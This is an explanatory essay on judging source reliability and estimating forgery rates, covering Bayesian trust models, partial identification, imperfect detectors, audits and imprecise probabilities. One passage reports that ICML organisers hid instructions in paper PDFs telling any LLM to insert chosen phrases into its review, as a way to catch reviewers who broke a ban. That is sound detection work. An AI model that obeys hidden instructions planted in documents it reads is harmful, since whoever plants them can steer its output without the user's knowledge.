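The philosopher Erik Olsson proposed a model in which a source can have any reliability x between 0 and 1, where x is the chance that its report is true. A source with x = 1 is always right and one with x = 0.5 is a coin toss. One with x = 0 always says the opposite of the truth, which the literature calls anti-reliability. The evaluator has a probability distribution over x. (Papers on this model call its mean "trust", but it is the chance that a report is true, not the chance that it comes from an honest process, so "expected reliability"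 is clearer.)

If M is the expected reliability, a report that H is true multiplies the odds of H by M/(1 − M). The evaluator also multiplies the weight on each possible x by

xh + (1 − x)(1 − h)

and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. This expression is the chance that a source with reliability x would have asserted H. When the claim seemed likely, high values of x gain weight, and when it seemed unlikely, low values do.

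An evaluator whose M is below one half treats a report of H as evidence against H. That may be right when a used-car dealer praises the worst car on the lot, but Merdes and colleagues find it troubling that the choice of prior can decide whether a report counts for or against a claim. An evaluator with M at exactly one half learns nothing about H from the report, so anyone who wants to learn from an unknown source has to start by trusting or distrusting it.

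### People do something similar

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people revise their belief in a claim and their trust in its source together. In one experiment, 99 participants rated how convincing claims were from 0 to 10, then rated them again after learning who had made them. One claim was that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough. Some participants were told that the speaker, Michael, was a clinical nurse specialist, and others that he was a drug addict. Reliable speakers raised the ratings by about 1.8 points, and unreliable ones lowered them by about 0.7. A replication with 79 online participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk found changes of +2.2 and −1.7.

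The drop suggests that people treat some speakers as anti-reliable, which Olsson's model permits and Bovens and Hartmann's does not. It is not conclusive, because an argument from ignorance might also play a part, as Merdes and colleagues note. A listener could reason that if valium cured coughs, somebody better placed than Michael would be saying so.

The evidence that claims affect trust is slightly weaker. Among 131 people who rated the speakers instead, expected claims raised perceived reliability by about 0.5 points and unexpected claims lowered it by 1.1. In the replication, expected claims had the same effect, but the estimated drop after unexpected claims was only 0.2 points and could not be distinguished from zero.

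In a last experiment, which made no mention of reliability, 416 participants read that a speaker had made an expected or unexpected claim. They then rated a second, unrelated claim by the same speaker about 0.6 points higher after an expected first claim than after an unexpected one. Nobody had told them that the unexpected claims were false, so people seem to trust a source less simply for saying something they doubt.

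### How well judging sources by expectation works

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, used simulations to measure the harm from misjudging the quality of evidence, and to test whether an evaluator can do better by judging a source on how well its claims fit expectations. Merdes and colleagues later ran the same tests on a version of Bovens and Hartmann's model that processes one report at a time.

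In each run, a simulated evaluator received ten reports about one hypothesis from one source. The researchers tested 21 values of the source's true reliability, from 0 to 1, and 21 values of how often the hypothesis was true, running each of the 441 combinations 1,000 times. Some evaluators updated their estimate of the source's reliability, starting from about two in three. The researchers compared these with a fixed evaluator, which used a reliability of 0.66 throughout, and an ideal one, which was given the true reliability. They scored the final beliefs by squared error (the Brier score), under which certainty in the truth scores 0 and a belief of 50% scores 0.25.

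When the evaluators started with a 50% belief in the hypothesis, both updating models were about as accurate as the fixed evaluator. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) report in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* that Olsson's model did slightly worse than the fixed evaluator when the source was considerably better than chance. Only the ideal evaluator coped with systematic liars. A liar's reports agree with each other, so an evaluator who begins with mild trust soon believes the lie, and then trusts the liar more because the reports match that belief. Olsson's model can represent a liar, but under these conditions it never identifies one.

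The researchers repeated the runs with evaluators whose starting belief matched the true frequency of the hypothesis, and this background knowledge helped. If 95% of hypotheses of some kind are true, a source that keeps denying them is probably unreliable. Olsson's model now estimated reliability quite well when the hypothesis was nearly always true or nearly always false, and it beat the fixed evaluator on sources that were wrong more often than right, although large errors remained.

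With highly reliable sources and extreme frequencies, the same knowledge made Olsson's model less accurate than both the fixed evaluator and its own uninformed version. The model's expectations carried so much weight that the reports had almost no effect. This is a serious weakness for anyone worried about forgery, because such an evaluator would dismiss an excellent witness to a rare event. Merdes (2018) gives a fair summary with the published simulation code, *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*: the strategy fails systematically under uncharitable conditions but can beat a fixed guess if background knowledge is accurate enough.

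Misjudging a source does not always matter much. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, explain that beliefs still converge on the truth if there is plenty of evidence, the pieces are independent, and the evaluator is right about which way each piece points. The fixed evaluator doubles the odds of H after each report for it and halves them after each report against, so its beliefs eventually converge on the truth with any source that is right more than half the time. But this only works when the evaluator hears the reports on both sides, and people rarely post clips of officials not taking bribes. An evaluator who sees only the incriminating clips, and who thinks ε is 1% when it is really 50%, will multiply the odds by 100 for each forgery and become more wrong each time.

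In the 2024 simulations, groups of 30, 60 or 90 evaluators received evidence from the world and, in some conditions, from one another. Hahn and colleagues counted a group as polarised if at least one member was over 99.9% sure that the hypothesis was true and another was over 99.9% sure that it was false. Without communication, groups with fixed trust never polarised, but some groups that judged sources by expectation did. Communication increased polarisation under both strategies, and could compound the effect of judging by expectation, particularly in larger groups. Average accuracy barely differed between the strategies. Every evaluator was trying only to be accurate, so polarisation alone is poor evidence that people are reasoning in bad faith.

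In the runs by von Sydow and colleagues, communicating evaluators who updated their trust approached the truth faster at first than those with fixed trust. The fixed-trust groups later caught up, and they overtook the updating groups when the evidence was right 66% of the time. By then, some of the updating groups had split into camps that each treated the other's reports as evidence for its own view.

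### Why neither model can bootstrap

Merdes and colleagues call the problem of learning both what is true and how reliable a source is from its reports alone the bootstrapping problem. They conclude that neither model solves it. Local updating fails because, as described above, it gives reports the wrong weight, depends on their order, and cannot recover from a bad start.

Global updating avoids those errors, but Merdes and colleagues object that an evaluator who uses it does not really learn about the source. The final belief in H can be calculated from the starting values and the full set of reports, so revising trust along the way seems unnecessary. This part of the objection seems too strong. An evaluator can also go through the reports one at a time and get the correct answer, provided they track how H and reliability depend on each other. What they have learned about the source then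 affects the weight of each new report. In the example of the account that repeats its claim, the first report multiplies the odds by 9 and the second by only 1.9.

Their other complaint is that more evidence does not wash out the starting assumption about reliability. This is a real problem, and in Olsson's model one can calculate how bad it is. The simulations began with a distribution whose weight on each x is proportional to x, which has a mean of two thirds. If k of n reports assert H, the correct calculation multiplies the odds of H by

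(k + 1) / (n − k + 1)

If eight out of ten reports assert H, the factor is 3, and if 80 out of 100 do, it is about 3.9. The factor never goes above 4 when 80% of reports assert H, no matter how many arrive, so an evaluator who started at 50% never becomes more than 80% sure.

The reports cannot establish whether H is true, because they are equally likely if H is true and the source is right 80% of the time as they are if H is false and the source is right 20% of the time. The starting distribution gave the first kind of source four times as much weight as the second, and the reports do not change that ratio. An evaluator with a different starting distribution could receive the same million reports and reach a different conclusion without making a mistake in the calculation.

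Bovens and Hartmann remove this ambiguity by assuming that the source is not a liar. The evaluator cannot confirm this from the reports, and will be badly wrong if the source is a liar.

Comparing reports with outcomes would help. The makers of a pregnancy test can learn how reliable it is because they eventually find out who was pregnant, whatever they believed beforehand. Hahn and colleagues point out that this works only for recurring events with observable outcomes. A court usually hears a witness on one disputed event, and it may never be possible to check independently whether the witness was right.

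## Whether the forgery rate can be learned

An evaluator who is unsure of the forgery rate, ε, cannot learn it just by examining more items if the forgeries are perfect. A larger sample helps to estimate most unknown proportions, such as the share of red marbles in an urn, because the colour of each marble drawn is visible. Nobody can see which items are perfect forgeries, so a larger sample only gives a better estimate of how often the items' visible features occur.

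### Many forgery rates fit the same data

Let θ be the share of honest items that incriminate someone, and ρ the share of forged items that do. The share of all items that incriminate someone is then

q = (1 − ε)θ + ερ

An evaluator who watches enough clips can learn q as precisely as they like, but q gives only one equation with three unknowns. In the bribery example, 207 of 10,000 clips showed a bribe, so q is 2.07%. If genuine clips again show a bribe 20% of the time for corrupt officials and 0.1% of the time for clean ones, three very different scenarios would produce that number.

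| Forgery rate ε | Officials who take bribes | Honest clips that show a bribe (θ) | Forged clips that show a bribe (ρ) | Forged share of bribery clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 2.07% | none exist | 0 |
| 2% | 5% | 1.1% | 50% | 48% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.1% | 9.95% | 96% |

In the first world nobody forges anything and one official in ten is corrupt. In the last, every official is clean and nearly every bribery clip is a forgery. About 2.07% of clips would show a bribe in all three worlds, so a million more clips would not help distinguish them. In statistical terms, these data do not identify ε, because even an unlimited supply of them would not determine its value.

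Knowing how often genuine clips show a bribe sets only a lower limit on the forgery rate. Suppose the evaluator has a large archive of certified genuine clips and learns from it that θ is 1.1%. About 98.9% of genuine clips show no bribe, compared with 97.9% of all clips, so genuine clips can make up at most 97.9 / 98.9, or 99.0%, of the total. The forgery rate must therefore be at least 1%, and it would equal 1% if every forgery showed a bribe. It could also be anything up to 100%, because forgers might be producing any number of clips that show no bribe.

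*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted et al., 2023) discusses the general problem of estimating one component's share of a mixture, given samples from the mixture and from that component. Most algorithms for this assume "irreducibility", which means that no portion of the unseen component is distributed exactly like the known one. The assumption holds if, for example, forgers never imitate one kind of genuine item, and the forgery rate can then be estimated from the shortage of that kind. Forgers who imitate the whole range of genuine items violate the assumption, and the algorithms then overestimate the genuine share. In the archive example, they would estimate a forgery rate of 1% when the true rate is 2%.

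Zhu and colleagues show that a weaker assumption is enough, but it requires outside knowledge about at least some items. If an audit found that 99.0% of the clips without a bribe were genuine, the evaluator could multiply the 99.0% ceiling by that share to get the correct trust of 98%.

### Where a Bayesian's beliefs end up

Bayes' rule does not solve this problem, because every clip is equally probable in the first and last worlds of the table. If those are the only two possibilities, two people who start out 90% and 10% confident that there are no forgers will stay at 90% and 10%.

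An evaluator who allows for every combination of ε, θ and ρ can rule out those that don't produce the observed q, but learns nothing further. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) describes the general pattern, in which the data narrow the values to a region that fits and the prior determines how belief is spread within it.

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, give a formula for the limit. Suppose that A and B are rival hypotheses and that a person is unsure how often incriminating items would appear under either. As items accumulate, the person's beliefs approach

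final odds of A to B = prior odds × f_A(q) / f_B(q)

Here f_A(q) is the probability density that the person assigned in advance to a long-run frequency of q if A were true, and f_B(q) is the same for B. An infinite stream of items is therefore equivalent to a single observation of q, and how much that observation favors A or B depends on what the person already assumed about honest sources and forgers. Two people with different assumptions will come to agree that about 2.07% of future clips will show a bribe, but they may never agree about how many officials are corrupt.

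More evidence of the same kind can reverse a conclusion. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a covert nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest faulty instruments.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that people who are only a little unsure how their evidence works can still end up disagreeing substantially. In their main example, two people watch the same stream of signals, each of which favours A or B. Both are almost certain what share of signals favours the truth, but one thinks it is, say, 70% and the other 71%. Both also allow a tiny chance that the signals are uninformative and could favour A at any frequency. If 70% of the signals favour A, the first person becomes nearly sure of A. The second expected either 71% or 29%, so they decide that the signals are uninformative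 and return to their prior. If the two started with beliefs in A of one third and two thirds, their final beliefs differ by at least about a third whatever signals they see. Both can predict this disagreement, and each is nearly certain that the other will be the one who fails to learn the truth.

The example seems artificial because it needs two people with extremely precise and slightly different expectations. In one family of cases the paper analyses, agreement survives if the probability people give to surprising frequencies falls off fast, as in a normal distribution, and fails if it falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution. In disputes about forgery, the simpler problem probably matters more. People have vague and differing ideas about forgers, and several of those ideas fit the data equally well.

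### Estimating the rate with an imperfect detector

An evaluator can estimate the forgery rate using a detector that does better than chance, even one too unreliable to trust on any single item. Epidemiologists estimate disease rates from imperfect diagnostic tests in the same way, using a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) review it in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*.

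The formula uses two terms from medical testing. Sensitivity is the chance that the test flags a real case, here a forgery, and specificity is the chance that it passes a non-case, here a genuine item. (Sensitivity in signal detection theory, written d′, is a different quantity.) The detector flags some forgeries correctly and some genuine items by mistake, so

flagged share = sensitivity × ε + (1 − specificity) × (1 − ε)

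Solving for ε gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate of prevalence:

ε = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier validation study had estimated the test's sensitivity at 0.941 and its specificity at 0.969. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, which was based on only 32 uninfected people.

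The problem is much worse with a weak detector. If sensitivity is 0.6 and specificity is 0.5, the denominator is 0.1, so every error in the numerator grows tenfold. A flagged share of 52% implies that 20% of items are forgeries, and a flagged share of 53% implies 30%. To bring the standard error down to one point at a forgery rate of 20%, the evaluator would need to run the detector on about 250,000 items, compared with 1,600 for a perfect test. Even that many items would not correct an error in the assumed specificity. If the specificity is actually 0.51, a flagged share of 52% implies a forgery rate of 27%, not 20%.

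A detector flags perfect forgeries exactly as often as it flags genuine items, so the share of items it flags is the same whatever the forgery rate. Sensitivity then equals 1 − specificity, and the formula for estimating the forgery rate, (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1), becomes 0/0, which is undefined.

In practice a detector will probably face a mixture of clumsy and perfect forgeries, which is more misleading because the formula gives a plausible number. Suppose 10% of items are forged and four fifths of the forgeries are perfect. The detector flags 90% of the clumsy forgeries and 5% of everything else, so it flags 6.7% of all items. A researcher who had tested it only on clumsy forgeries would enter a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, and would get a forgery rate of 2%, which is correct for the clumsy forgeries but omits all the perfect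 ones.

### Audits, exposures and confessions

The evaluator needs information from outside the items to learn the rate of perfect forgeries, and the most direct way to get it is an audit. An auditor might check a random sample of clips of officials, for example, against bank records, the original files on the phones that recorded them, or interviews with people who were in the room.

Suppose an auditor checks 300 random items and finds no forgeries. If the forgery rate is ε, the chance of this result is (1 − ε)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when ε is 0.99%. The 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about 1%. In general, the limit after n clean audits is about 3/n, so it takes about 3,000 of them to bring it down to 0.1%. (Whether that is worth the cost depends on what a mistake would cost.)

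Clean audits greatly increase the evidential weight of a single item for an evaluator who began by treating every forgery rate as equally likely. That weight depends only on the mean of the evaluator's distribution over forgery rates, which falls from 50% to 1 in 302. If the honest process never errs and forgers always produce incriminating items, the likelihood ratio of one incriminating item rises from 2 to 302.

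The audit would provide almost no direct evidence about bribery clips, because only about six of 300 random clips would show a bribe. Even with a forgery rate of 1%, 48% of bribery clips would be forgeries if θ were 1.1% and every forgery showed a bribe. To estimate the forged share among bribery clips, an evaluator should draw the random sample from those clips.

The limit of 3/n also assumes that the auditor resolves every case correctly. If the outside check exposes only half of the forgeries, the limit from 300 clean results rises from 1% to 2%. If the auditor cannot settle 30 of the 300 cases, and any of those might be forged, the data are compatible with a rate above 10%. Dropping those 30 cases would lower the limit but could hide forgeries, because skilled forgers may well prefer scenes that nobody can check.

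Later exposures and confessions are also evidence from outside the item, but the exposed items are rarely a random sample. The share of items that people expose as forgeries is the forgery rate multiplied by the chance that a forgery gets exposed. If people have exposed one item in a thousand, the forgery rate could be 0.1% if every forgery gets exposed, or 10% if only one in a hundred does. As long as the exposures are correct, counting them gives a minimum for the forgery rate, but the true rate may be far higher if many forgeries are perfect.

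A sudden increase in scrutiny can narrow the range of plausible forgery rates. Suppose a scandal leads investigators to re-examine everything one agency has released, and they expose three times as many forgeries per item as investigators usually do. If this agency's items were no more likely to be forged than anyone else's, ordinary scrutiny exposes at most a third of forgeries, and the true rate is at least three times the rate usually found. It could be higher, since these investigators may have missed some too.

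Confessions have a similar bias. An anonymous survey removes some of the reasons to lie, but people who forged something may still deny it or decline to take part.

### Measuring fabricated papers and AI-written reviews

Some of the most careful recent attempts to measure this kind of rate come from scientific publishing, where paper mills fabricate research manuscripts and sell them to people who want publications. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a text classifier on the titles and abstracts of retracted paper-mill articles and an equal number of presumably genuine ones. The classifier flagged 9.87% of 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024.

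The classifier had a sensitivity of 0.87 in both of Scancar and colleagues' validation sets, but its specificity was 0.96 in one and 0.99 in the other. Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to the flagged share gives a rate of about 7.1% with the lower specificity and 10.3% with the higher one. Their 95% confidence interval for the flagged share, 9.83% to 9.90%, covers only sampling error, which is tiny with 2.6 million papers and far smaller than the uncertainty about the classifier.

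Neither validation set was a random sample. Somebody had already caught or suspected the fabricated papers, so the classifier's sensitivity to papers from more skilful mills could be much lower than 0.87, which would make the estimates too low. The genuine papers came largely from four elite journals, Nordic institutions and highly cited Taiwanese research. The classifier might wrongly flag more papers from ordinary journals, which would make the estimates too high. It flagged only about 1% of papers from the early 2000s, before the first reports of paper mills, which is somewhat reassuring, although topics and writing conventions have changed since then.

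Peer review allows three methods to be compared in one setting. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned some of its 2026 reviewers from using large language models (LLMs) at all. A reviewer who broke this rule was passing off a review as entirely their own work. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid instructions in each paper's PDF where a human reader would not see them. The instructions told any LLM to include two phrases, chosen at random from a list of 170,000, in its review. The organisers found violations in 795 reviews, about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 written under the ban.

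The method almost never flags an innocent reviewer. By design, the chance of even one coincidental match across all the reviews was about 1 in 10,000. But the method misses anyone who rewrites the output or removes the hidden text, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it may catch only some of the most careless violations.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) reports two other measures. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 165 of the 732 reviewers who said they had worked under the ban (22.5%) admitted to using an LLM. The researchers also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text. Among sampled reviews of papers assigned to the ban, it classified 52.2% as human-written and 47.8% as AI-generated or mixed.

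These figures partly measure different things. The hidden phrases (1.5%) catch pasted text, the survey (22.5%) counts people who used an LLM for anything, and Pangram (47.8%) looks for reviews that read like AI output. The survey figure should be higher than Pangram's, because someone who asks an LLM to explain a paper and then writes their own review has broken the rule without leaving any AI text. Since it is lower, either many users denied using an LLM or did not respond (only about 7% of the conference's reviewers completed the survey), or Pangram flagged many human reviews.

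With the Rogan–Gladen formula, the estimated rate depends on how accurate the detector is. If Pangram catches 90% of reviews with AI text and wrongly flags 5% of the others, about 50% of reviews contain AI text. If it wrongly flags 20% of the others, about 40% do. Finding out which is closer would take an audit, and there is no obvious way to check what reviewers did at home.

In *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) used the dates of reviews as a partial substitute. They trained detectors on reviews from 2021, when AI-written reviews were presumably very rare, and on synthetic reviews from a DeepSeek model. The detector flagged only 2 of 3,824 reviews from the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), before LLM use had spread among reviewers, so its specificity on those reviews must have been very high.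 Its sensitivity is much less certain because every synthetic review came from one model and one prompt. The detector flagged 20% of reviews from 2025, which probably underestimates how many reviewers used AI.

A rate measured in one place may be badly wrong elsewhere. The paper-mill classifier flagged 36% of cancer papers whose first author worked in China and 2% of those from the United States. Rules can also change the rate. Among ICML reviewers randomly assigned to a policy by the organisers, Kim and colleagues found that Pangram classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written under a ban on LLM use and 35.4% under a policy that allowed limited use. With the same method, Shen and Wang flagged 12% of reviews at the journal *Nature Communications* in 2025 and 20% at ICLR. The previous year's figures would have been too low by a factor of nearly three at ICLR and about seven at the journal.

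## One probability, a range of probabilities or the worst case

When no audit is possible, an evaluator may have only a rough judgement that the forgery rate, ε, lies between 1% and 50%. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about what the evaluator should then believe. Some recommend a single probability, some recommend a range of probabilities, and others would prepare for the worst rate in the range.

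One example can show how the three approaches differ. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that an official took a bribe, and then sees a clip of it. The honest process would always produce the clip if the official were guilty and never if the official were innocent, while forgers would produce it in either case. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/ε, where ε is the forgery rate. If ε is 1%, the clip raises the probability of a bribe from 10% to about 92%. If ε is 50%, the probability rises only to about 18%.

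### A single prior over the forgery rate

Precise Bayesians hold that a rational person's degree of belief is always one number. If an evaluator spreads belief evenly over the rates from 1% to 50%, the mean rate is 25.5%, which gives the clip a likelihood ratio of 3.9 and the bribe a probability of about 30%. This probability also determines which bets the evaluator should take. A ticket that pays $100 if the official took the bribe is worth about $30 to the evaluator, who should buy it for less and sell it for more.

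The trouble is that there are several ways to spread belief evenly.

| What the evaluator treats as equally likely | Mean forgery rate | Probability of the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| Every rate from 1% to 50% | 25.5% | 30% |
| Every doubling of the rate (1% to 2%, 10% to 20%) | 12.5% | 47% |
| Every likelihood ratio from 2 to 100 | 4.0% | 74% |

Any of the three rows could represent ignorance about how much the clip is worth. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* makes this a general objection to representing ignorance with a single distribution, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) summarises it. Someone with no opinion about a quantity should have no opinion about its inverse either, but a distribution that is even over the quantity is uneven over its inverse. Climate scientists face the same choice because they can model either how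 long ice stays in a cloud or, equivalently, how fast it falls.

A precise Bayesian can reply that rationality permits more than one answer. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) defends precise probabilities but notes that this doesn't require everyone to have the same ones. Two colleagues at 30% and 74% could then both be rational. This makes the view consistent, but it does little to help an evaluator choose a number. The charge of arbitrariness seems right, since nothing in the evidence favours one row over another.

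### A set of priors

Defenders of imprecise credences, including the statistician Peter Walley and the philosopher James Joyce, think the evaluator should not choose a row. They represent a state of belief by the set of all probability functions that the evidence leaves open. Joyce, who credits the metaphor to Elga, describes the set as a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. Each member applies Bayes' rule separately. In the example, one member thinks ε is 1%, another thinks it is 50%, and the rest fall between them, so the committee's probabilities for the bribe run from 18% to 92%.

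Joyce, in a passage that Elga quotes, calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence". On this view the evidence is too unspecific to support a single probability, so even an evaluator with unlimited computing power would have no reason to settle on 30%.

A simple rule for the committee is to require unanimity. Every member would buy the $100 ticket for less than $18, and every member would sell it for more than $92. Between those prices the members disagree, so the evaluator may buy, sell or do nothing. Walley and Joyce would say this accurately reflects how little the evaluator knows.

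Many people seem to treat unknown chances differently from known ones. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". The first choice makes sense only if the chance of blue is below one third, and the second only if it is above one third, so a set of probabilities can explain both choices but no single probability can. But the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a proposal by the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that people may suspect whoever offers the bet of rigging the odds. Such suspicion is reasonable when dealing with forgers, and a precise Bayesian can include it in the prior.

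Precise Bayesians also say that they do distinguish a known rate from an unknown one, because their beliefs respond differently to later evidence in the two cases. A first clip is equally strong evidence whether ε is known to be 50% or every rate is equally likely, but later clips that agree with it add much less if the rate is unknown. This is a good answer about learning, but it does not explain why anyone would prefer known odds when betting on a single clip.

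Sets are also arbitrary, because somebody has to choose the limits. If the lowest rate the evaluator takes seriously is 0.1% instead of 1%, the top of the range rises from 92% to 99%. If the highest is 80% instead of 50%, the bottom falls from 18% to 12%. With an even prior, the first change moves the probability only from 30.3% to 30.7%. If the limits are vague, one could use a set of sets, and then a set of those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a model of belief need only be as complicated as its purpose requires. That is a sensible place to stop, but it means that imprecise credences reduce arbitrary choices without eliminating them.

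### The worst rate within a bound

The statistician Peter Huber started from a different question: how can a method still work if some of the data are not what they should be? In his contamination model, the data come from

(1 − ε)P + εQ

where P is the process the statistician has in mind and Q could be anything at all. This has the same form as the mixture of an honest process and a forger, except that the statistician makes no assumptions about how the forger behaves. The value of ε serves as an upper bound, since part of Q may be identical to P.

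Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, looked for a minimax test between two hypotheses when the data from either may be contaminated. Such a test makes the worst error rate that contamination could cause as low as possible. Huber's test calculates each item's likelihood ratio as usual, replaces any ratio above an upper limit or below a lower one with that limit, and multiplies the results. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026) notes that such tests exist for any finite number of observations, so the guarantee does not depend on a large sample.

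The limits follow from imagining the most damaging contamination. Suppose honest cameras supply a clear clip of a bribe 10% of the time for guilty officials and 0.01% of the time for clean ones, a ratio of 1,000. They supply an ambiguous clip 30% and 10% of the time, a ratio of 3. If at most 1% of clips are contaminated, the forgers who frame clean officials do most damage by making only clear clips. The ratio for a clear clip then falls to

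(0.99 × 0.10) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01) = 9.8

and the ratio for an ambiguous clip stays at 3. Three ambiguous clips from separate sources, with a combined ratio of 27, now count for more than one clear clip. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests* (2024) extends this approach to broader hypotheses and to evaluators who decide as they go along when to stop collecting data.

In the running example, with a bound of 50%, the clip provides no evidence in the worst case under Huber's model. If the official is clean, forgers could produce the clip half the time. If the official is guilty, they could replace half of the genuine clips with innocent ones. The clip is then equally likely under both hypotheses, so the probability of a bribe stays at 10%. An evaluator who is sure that forgers always incriminate the official can rule out these replacements, which raises the worst-case probability to the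 18% found earlier.

Maximin rules apply similar caution to decisions. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, give conditions on preferences under which a person ranks options by their lowest expected value across a set of priors. With the range from 18% to 92%, someone using this rule would buy the ticket only for less than $18 and sell it only for more than $92. The worst forgery rate for a buyer is 50%, because the accusation is then least likely to be true, and for a seller it is 1%.

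Critics complain that worst-case rules lead to paralysis. As the upper bound on ε approaches 100%, the clip's likelihood ratio falls towards 1 even on the milder assumption about forgers, and a maximin evaluator ends up ignoring the clip. The rule also disregards how plausible the worst case is, so an evaluator who thinks a 50% rate barely conceivable acts the same as one who expects it.

This objection succeeds against a bound chosen merely to be safe. It is weaker if the evaluator has reasons for the bound, or first removes the priors that seem least credible. Elga describes such a rule from Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, which takes the minimum only over priors that are reliable enough. A maximin evaluator can also always reach a decision. At a price of $50, the unanimity rule gives no verdict, while maximin recommends against both buying and selling. *Objective and Subjective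 Rationality* combines the two rules using one set of priors. A choice is "objectively rational" if every prior supports it, and "subjectively rational" if its minimum expected value is at least as high as the alternative's. An evaluator could use unanimity for conclusions that must convince other people, and maximin when unanimity gives no conclusion but they still have to act.

### When evidence widens the range

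Learning something can make imprecise beliefs less precise, an effect called dilation. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic results on it in 1993.

It can happen when an evaluator does not know which way forgers push. Suppose an official is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, and a clip will arrive that either incriminates or clears them. Honest clips are right 70% of the time. Forgers supply 40% of clips and know the truth, but the evaluator has no idea whether they mostly stage scenes that really happened off camera or mostly invent scenes that did not. The chance that the clip is right is

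0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × (chance that a forger sides with the truth)

which could be anything from 42% to 82%. An incriminating clip therefore moves the probability of guilt from exactly 50% to a range of 42% to 82%, and a clip that clears the official moves it to a range of 18% to 58%. Whichever clip arrives, the evaluator ends up with a wide range around the original 50%. A precise Bayesian who thinks forgers equally likely to side with the truth or against it would move to 62% or 38%.

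This would not happen with fewer forgers. If they supplied 20% of clips, an incriminating clip would put the probability of guilt between 56% and 76%, which is vague but clearly points to guilt. However, *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that dilation can persist in some robust Bayesian models even as the sample grows without limit.

The philosopher Roger White argues that dilation makes imprecise credences absurd. In his example, you know nothing about a claim X. White paints over a fair coin so that you cannot tell which side is heads, then writes whichever of X and "not X" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. The coin lands with X facing up, so it landed heads if X is true and tails if X is false. Your belief in heads, which was exactly 50%, must now match your belief in X, which ranges from 0 to 100%. The same would have happened if "not X" had landed facing up.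 Under the Reflection Principle, which White appeals to, you should already hold any belief that you know you will rationally hold later. Your belief in heads should then apparently range from 0 to 100% even before the toss, although you know that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

Defenders reply that the two outcomes lead to different states of belief even though the ranges match. The committee members who are confident in X become confident of heads if X lands facing up, and of tails if "not X" does. The range omits this difference, so it does not fully describe the belief. But Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that people who accept Joyce's account must either give a strong reason to reject Reflection or admit that beliefs in White's case are precise. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion arise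 in a much broader class of theories, which makes dilation look less like a defect peculiar to sets of probabilities.

White's example does not show that the wide range misrepresents the evidence. If forgers might side with the truth or against it, their clip could count either way. But dilation causes problems when people act on the range. Suppose a maximin evaluator can buy the $100 ticket for $45 in the example with 40% forgers. Before the clip arrives, the ticket is worth $50, so the evaluator should buy it. The ticket's lowest expected value is $42 after an incriminating clip and $18 after one that clears the official, so the evaluator would refuse it either way. The evaluator would therefore pay to decide before seeing free evidence. A precise Bayesian never has a reason to do that, as the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. The maximin evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing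 a plan in advance and keeping to it, since buying the ticket regardless of what the clip shows has an expected profit of $5 under every prior.

### Elga's two bets

Elga's argument against imprecise credences is also about decisions made in sequence. Someone offers you two bets on a claim H, one immediately after the other, and you know in advance that both are coming:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
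- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Elga's main premise is that no perfectly rational person would refuse both bets, because taking both guarantees a profit of $5.

An evaluator who puts the probability of the bribe at 30% values Bet A at about $7 and Bet B at about −$2, and so takes A and refuses B. If the probability instead ranges from 18% to 92%, the value of Bet A ranges from −$8 to $10 and that of Bet B from −$5 to $13. The unanimity rule then permits the evaluator to refuse each bet, and maximin applied to each bet separately requires it.

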